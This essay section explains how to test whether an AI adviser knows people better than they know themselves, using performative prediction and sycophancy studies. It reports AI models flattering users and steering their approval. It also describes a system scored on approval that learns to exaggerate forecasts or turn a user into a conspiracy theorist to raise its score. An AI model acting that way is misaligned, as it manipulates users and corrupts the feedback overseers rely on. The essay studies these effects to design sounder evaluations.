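Rosati (1995) reached a similar conclusion through two different arguments, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. First, the informed adviser may care about things that the actual person doesn't. To understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends, the adviser needs empathy. If the woman has none, she may not care about the adviser's wishes, and it is unclear why they should have authority over her. Second, to fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one, the adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality left to prefer either with.

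Defenders have answers to both arguments. Philosophy, et cetera (2005), a blog, quotes Railton's reply to the charge that the adviser is a stranger, which is that new information about a way of life can move a person only by engaging a sentiment she already has. In reply to Sobel, Gwern argues that most of the objections lose their force if the ideal judge may sometimes err. One reader of his outline adds that when differently informed versions of a person recommend different lives, the two lives may not be comparable. Some choices would still be easy, such as the choice between a day with a good book and a day of being beaten up.

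Norlin's suggestion is the most useful to a tester. He points out that Rosati's arguments apply to a person who knows everything about her options, and no longer apply if "full information" means only what she is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011) likewise argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an informed self could reasonably want for a person only what it could convey to her.

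Sobel himself later defended the motive behind the idea. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) compares it to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful taster would cleanse her palate between flavours and change the order she tastes them in. These steps are meant to make sure she is reacting to what the ice cream is really like, so they don't presuppose a correct answer. Similarly, the accountant could spend a month at the Lisbon office and read honest accounts from people who went and people who stayed.

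She would then be better informed, though still far from fully informed. If she read the accounts in the opposite order and changed her mind, the tester would have found a small-scale version of Sobel's first problem.

A company could also claim that its model knows what she would want if she were fully informed. No evidence could count against that claim, because whenever she disagreed, the company could reply that she was not informed enough.

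### Fixing the verdict before the forecasts

A tester who can't settle these disputes can still stop them from distorting the result. She should set the main verdict and its date in a public plan before the test starts. Otherwise she could look at the Lisbon results after 12 and 24 months and report whichever date suits her. The accountant and the model should then both forecast that verdict, because the accountant may give a different answer if she thinks she is predicting her daily mood rather than her later approval.

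The tester should also report several other verdicts. In this invented example, the tester takes cases where a person's choice and the model's differ, and assigns 600 people by lot to their own choice and 600 to the model's. People give the informed verdict after reading accounts by participants who took the other option, and a verdict after ten years stands in for one in old age.

| Verdict | Own choice | Model's choice | Model's lead (95% range) |
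|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily rating over the first year (0 to 10) | 6.3 | 5.9 | −0.4 (−0.6 to −0.2) |
| Thought it was right after one year | 61% | 70% | +9 points (4 to 14) |
| Thought it was right after reading the accounts | 63% | 65% | +2 points (−3 to 7) |
| Thought it was right after ten years | 66% | 64% | −2 points (−7 to 3) |

If the tester had reported only the second row, the model would look like the better judge of people's lives. It was better at picking the option that people would approve of after a year, but the people were clearly better at picking the one that would give them better days, and the other two verdicts don't show which side was better. She should call the general question unsettled, though the results for approval and daily feelings still stand.

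A reversal should mean two clear results in opposite directions, as in the first two rows. One clear result and three uncertain ones are neither a reversal nor agreement. Reporting four verdicts also gives the model four chances to win by luck. If it were no better than the people and had a 2.5% chance of a false win on each verdict, it would win at least one about 10% of the time, assuming the four were independent. The plan therefore has to specify which verdict is the main one.

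The tester can also ask people, before and after the choice, what they value. If the model's lead comes mostly from people whose values moved towards the option it recommended, the result depends on how much weight their earlier values deserve. In that case, she should report the result separately for people whose values stayed the same.

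## When advice produces the approval it is scored on

Choosing in advance which verdict will count, and when, doesn't help if the model can change that verdict. Suppose the chatbot tells the accountant that she will be glad if she goes to Lisbon. She goes, partly because of this prediction. She remembers it on lonely evenings, and after a year she says that going was right. The company counts her answer as a success for its model. But she might have said the same about staying at home if the chatbot had recommended that just as confidently.

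A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts. When a model predicts that a person will approve of a choice and advises her to make it, the result can be advice-induced endorsement, meaning that she approves of the choice partly because the model recommended it. People tend to favour what they have chosen even without advice, so advice-induced endorsement is an additional reason to distrust a high approval rate.

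### A forecast that makes itself true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges her more interest. The higher payments make a default more likely, which makes the bank's forecast look more accurate than it was.

Approval can work in the same way. Suppose a chatbot tells every user who takes a post abroad that she has a probability *p* of being glad she went. In a simple model, the share who later say they are glad is:

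*q* = *b* + *γp*

Here *b* is the share who would be glad if they had heard no forecast, and *γ* is how strongly the forecast influences them. Let *b* be 0.3 and *γ* be 0.6. The company starts with a correct forecast of 30%, but once users hear it, 48% of them are glad (0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3). The company updates the forecast to 48%, and then 59% are glad. Each update closes 40% of the remaining gap, until the forecast matches the outcome:

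*p* = *b* ÷ (1 − *γ*) = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75

The chatbot now tells users they have a 75% chance of being glad, and 75% of them are, so its forecast is perfectly calibrated. Without the chatbot's influence, only 30% would be glad.

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like this performatively stable, because retraining the model on the new data gives the same forecast. They prove that retraining settles on such a forecast if, among other conditions, outcomes don't react too strongly to changes in the forecast. In this example, *γ* has to be below 1.

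The company can't detect the model's influence by checking the forecast against the results. A model with no influence, whose users would have been glad 75% of the time anyway, would produce the same data. To measure the influence, the company would have to vary the forecast. If it told one random group 60% and another 80%, 66% of the first group and 78% of the second would be glad. The forecasts differ by 20 points and the outcomes by 12, so *γ* is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6.

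The Brier score gives a model a reason to exaggerate:

| Forecast | Do users hear it? | Share who are glad | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 30% | 0.21 |
| 30% | Yes | 48% | 0.28 |
| 75% | Yes | 75% | 0.19 |
| 100% | Yes | 90% | 0.10 |

The model that scores best is the one that tells everyone they will be happy. A system that learned by trial and error which announcements scored best would end up doing the same, even if nobody had designed it to influence people. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, where a coin's bias shifts towards the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is also more extreme than the stable one. The figures in the table are invented, and real users would probably stop believing a chatbot that promised happiness to everyone. But the Brier score's reward for honesty, described earlier, holds only when the forecaster can't affect the outcome.

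In the extreme case where *b* is 0 and *γ* is 1, *q* equals *p*, so whatever rate the chatbot announces comes true and every forecast is calibrated. If it announces 50% to everyone, half of them are glad, but the forecast gives no information about which half. An observer who saw only the matching figures might conclude, as Perdomo (2025) puts it in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, "It's just a great predictor." Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass every calibration check of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

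### Published forecasts and predicted favours

Economists worried about the opposite problem, that publishing a forecast would make it wrong. If farmers read that the price of wheat will be high, they plant more and the price falls. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a correct public forecast can exist, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election polls that year. Suppose a forecast of 10 dollars leads farmers to plant so much that the price is 6, and a forecast of 6 leads them to plant so little that the price is 10. Somewhere in between, perhaps at 8, the forecast equals the price it causes. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that the proof requires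 only that the outcome stay within limits and change continuously with the forecast.

Later economists qualified the result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster would have to know how far people will believe the forecast, which is a demanding requirement. A learning system can avoid it. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can efficiently find a calibrated forecast by issuing forecasts and recording what follows, without knowing how people react.

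Palacio-Vera also describes groups in which everyone does what they expect the others to do, as in a bank run. If such people fully believe a public forecast, their belief can make it come true, even where no forecast kept private could have been correct.

People can have this effect on themselves. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman reported that predicting an act can make a person more likely to do it. According to *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* (Yamaguchi, 2007), a Japanese reanalysis of the data, callers asked 46 people whether they would agree to collect money for the American Cancer Society for three hours, and 47.8% said they would. When they were asked to do it three days later, 31.1% agreed. Among 46 people who had made no prediction, 4.2% agreed.

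The third figure suggests that people overestimated themselves enormously and then partly lived up to their predictions. Comparing only the first two figures makes the overestimate look moderate. Yamaguchi adds that if predictions had no influence, the correlation between people's predictions and their behavior could not have been above .22, because so few people would have volunteered. The real correlation was about .59. (Yamaguchi gives .81, but one entry in his table is ten higher than its totals allow.) Most of the apparent self-knowledge therefore came from the act of predicting.

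Asking people to predict whether they will do something can also make them less likely to do it. Sherman's team asked female students to write an essay in favour of banning men from visiting their dormitories. Of those who had not predicted their response, 67% agreed. Of those who had, 29% predicted that they would agree and 33% did. These groups were very small, with 21 and 15 students at the final request.

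Asking people to predict their own behavior can change it, but not reliably. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, telephoned 60 students on the eve of the 1984 presidential election and asked about half of them whether they would vote. All of those asked said yes, and about 87% of them voted, compared with about 62% of the others. But a similar experiment on registering to vote found no clear effect, and Yamaguchi lists a study of the 1986 Senate elections in which turnout was practically the same in both groups. He thinks the effect appears mainly for respectable acts that people often fail to do, when someone asks them in person or by telephone shortly beforehand. A careful comparison of a person's forecasts with a model's therefore has to consider that the person's forecasts, like the model's, may affect what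 the person does.

### Believing that a machine has predicted one's choice

An AI model might influence people even if it never tells them its prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could open two boxes or only the second one. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would open only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that she would open both. The researchers told participants that the contents were already fixed, so opening both boxes always paid a dollar more than opening only the second.

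In the first experiment, 41% of 100 participants gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% of 100 when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In a second experiment with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave it up with the AI and 15% without it. The AI made no real prediction in any of the experiments, and the researchers gave no information about its accuracy.

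Some participants in the second experiment first chatted with a model instructed to make them feel understood and predicted. It asked about a recent purchase and their attitude to luck, described their personality, and told them it knew what they would do next. The chat made no difference. Afterward, 42% gave up the dollar, compared with 45% of those who had only the words "AI system" to go on.

On average, participants thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted can expect $1.86 from taking only the second box and $2.14 from taking both. By this reasoning, giving up the dollar makes sense only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. Some participants may have believed it was, but those who gave up the dollar did not rate the AI's accuracy clearly higher than the others did.

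The effect also occurs when a human expert makes the prediction. In hypothetical stories about a job interview, a phone plan and freelance work, participants gave up the equivalent of the sure dollar in 27% of choices when an AI had made a prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results of each. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and both boxes for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is possible, because the improvement came from the people predicted to take both boxes, whose second box was always empty. After a few rounds, they had good reason to take the sure dollar as well, so they may have been learning how the game paid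 rather than coming to believe the prediction. Either way, someone who saw only the accuracy figures would have thought the AI was getting to know the players.

### Advisers that get high marks

A flattering adviser can change how a person judges her own conduct and be rated more highly for it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong. On average, in 51% of cases, eleven AI models told the writers they were not at fault.

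The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which endorsed what the person had done for only half of them. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than the others did. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version that *Science* published in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all.

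People reported these opinions and intentions immediately after the conversation, so the study doesn't show that they went on to apologise less. The live experiment compared two chatbots, so it also doesn't show whether flattery made people surer of themselves or the other chatbot made them less sure. But if the company had asked "Was this advice right for you?", the chatbot that gave worse advice by other people's standards would probably have scored higher.

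Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in real use. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The team used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they could lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really her own, or to actions that went against her values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms.

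In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot's influence produced the approval. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may like to defer, and long, supportive conversations about personal matters may also please users for other reasons.

The researchers also found users who regretted what they had done, including some who sent a message the chatbot wrote for them and later complained that "it wasn't me". About 270 conversations, or 0.018%, contained signs that a user had acted against her own values. The true number is probably higher, since a user who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. A company that relies on ratings would record the user's approval at the time and never learn of her regret.

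One of the warning signs in the study is a user saying things like "you know better than me". Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with such signs were more likely to have the potential for harm, and that this potential was more often realised. The same model judged the signs and the harm, so its judgments may have produced part of the link. But the link fits the boxes experiment. If it is real, approval is the weakest evidence that the model knows people better when it comes from people who already believe that it does.

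A system scored on people's approval can have an incentive to change them, even without flattery. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but once he believes them, he wants more. If the system is scored on his approval at each moment, it loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that. Over three or more rounds, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring a system by a person's original preferences isn't safe either. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's wishes on the first day might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

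### Keeping the adviser out of its own score

Even a forecast that stays sealed until the verdict is given can influence people. Participants in the boxes experiments heard no prediction before they chose, but believing that one existed still changed what many of them did. Researchers should therefore tell every group in the study the same thing about the forecasts. Sealing also can't undo the influence of months of earlier conversations with the same model, and it tests the model only as a forecaster, not as the adviser that the company sells.

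To find out what the advice changes, researchers need a comparison group that gets none. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework compares one model in use with another and leaves out the case where no model is in use, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. In the simple equation, researchers can use the group without advice to measure *b*. The comparison fails if people in that group ask another chatbot, and even if they don't, researchers can't use it to distinguish a wise adviser from a persuasive one.

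A stricter test assigns advisers to recommend opposite options. Suppose two models, A and B, advise people on whether to take a post abroad. For each person, the model first privately records which option it predicts they will be glad they chose. A random draw then decides whether the adviser argues for that option or the other one, with equal confidence and care. A third group gets no advice. In this invented example, each group has 500 people and everyone follows the advice. A year later, the researchers ask everyone whether their choice was right.

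| Share who say the choice was right | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70% | 70% |
| Adviser argues for the model's real pick | 80% | 80% |
| Adviser argues for the other option | 76% | 44% |
| Gap between the real pick and the other option | 4 points | 36 points |

Both companies could truthfully advertise that 80% of users were glad they took the advice, and that this was ten points better than no advice. But people were nearly as pleased when Model A's adviser argued for the option it had predicted would be wrong for them. The gap was 4 points, with a 95% range from about −1 to 9, so Model A's picks may not reflect any knowledge of these people. The approval came from hearing a confident recommendation. Model B's gap had a range from about 30 to 42, so which option it picked mattered a great deal.

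Real people would not all follow the advice, and in the chatbot advice trial about a quarter said they hadn't. Suppose half of the people who hear the wrong recommendation from Model B's adviser ignore it, take the other option and are as pleased as those who heard the right one. Approval in that group rises from 44% to 62%, and the gap shrinks from 36 points to 18. A small gap may therefore mean either that the model knew little or that people knew enough to resist bad advice. To tell these apart, the researchers need to record what each person did.

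The test can also mislead if a model picks the option that is easier to sell. Model B might have picked Lisbon for the accountant because she is easily talked into adventures, which would have made the adviser's case for home harder to argue. To check this, researchers can add people whose option is decided by lot, with no recommendation from anyone, as in the design for disagreements between a person and a model. If the gap disappears for them, Model B was good at picking options that were easy to sell. Ethics also limits the test, because the adviser sometimes argues for the option the model rated worse. People would have to consent, and once they know the advice may be reversed, they will trust it less than they would trust the real product.

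Delaying the verdict lets the effect of a single conversation wear off. But the delay helps little if the accountant talks to the chatbot every evening, because each conversation can renew the effect. The researchers would have to stop the chatbot from discussing the decision until she gave her verdict. Even then, some of the approval produced by the advice would remain, such as her gladness about a child she would not otherwise have had.

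The last safeguard is to score the model on something it can't influence. Public records aren't enough, because Greenwald and colleagues checked official voting lists and found that asking people a single question had apparently changed who voted. Payroll and bank records have the same weakness, since a woman convinced that her job is right for her may work harder and stay longer. The safest criteria are facts that are already fixed but that neither the model nor the person knows, such as the result of a blood test from the day before. But few such facts show whether a move to Lisbon was a good idea.

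### Persuasion or learning

Someone could object that these safeguards treat all influence as contamination, even though good advice changes people's minds. A doctor who explains why a patient needs an operation makes her more likely to have it and to be glad she did. In the equation, the 30% who would be glad without a forecast may not be the ones who judge correctly. Perhaps the other 45% would have been miserable only because they gave up too early, and the forecast gave them the patience to stay.

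The objection is right that a change of mind isn't a fault in itself. Cheng and colleagues' less flattering chatbot may also have changed minds, by getting people to consider the other side of a quarrel. Carroll and colleagues point out that the system's influence can seem desirable if the story about Bob changes but the mathematics stays the same. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with music that he dislikes at first and later loves, few people would complain. The value of *γ* therefore can't show whether the influence is desirable.

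The opposite-advice test can still give a sign of learning. Persuasion should work about equally well in either direction, as with Model A, but a person who is learning something true about her situation should be harder to convince of the opposite.

Another sign is that people become more accurate about themselves. Suppose 200 people rate their mood every day for six months, and an adviser then tells them that they would do well living alone abroad. Before and after the conversation, each person estimates the probability that their ratings were higher on days spent alone than on days in company. This was true of 110 of the 200. The advice cannot change the answer, because the ratings were recorded before it was given.

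| | Stated probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 60% for everyone | 0.25 |
| After persuasion | 80% for everyone | 0.31 |
| After learning | 80% for half the people, 30% for the others | 0.19 |

In the last row, the ratings were higher on days alone for 80% of the people who said 80%, and for 30% of those who said 30%. Persuasion made everyone surer and less accurate, while learning helped people tell which group they belonged to. If the researchers had instead asked whether people would still be living alone in a year, the persuaded group might have scored better by making its own forecast come true.

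Researchers can also test whether the approval depends on the adviser's reasons. They can have two groups hear the recommendation with equal enthusiasm, but give only one group accurate facts about the Lisbon office. If both groups approve equally a year later, the facts did not add to the approval. Researchers can then tell people which of the adviser's claims turned out to be false. Someone who learned from the claims should revise her opinion at least a little. Someone who keeps defending the choice with new reasons looks more like the participants in the choice blindness studies, who explained choices they had never made. This sign is weaker than the others, though, because by then she may have good reasons of her own for liking Lisbon.

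None of these tests covers advice that changes what a person cares about, because there is no fact she could become more accurate about. A tester can ask her beforehand whether she would welcome the change and afterwards whether she does, and credit the model only if she says yes both times. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar rule, which rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They compare eight ways of scoring a system whose users' preferences can change, and the ones that avoid bad influence are so strict that in many situations the system would do best to do nothing. Requiring a yes both times would also give no credit to a teacher whose pupils didn't want to read novels until she made them read some.
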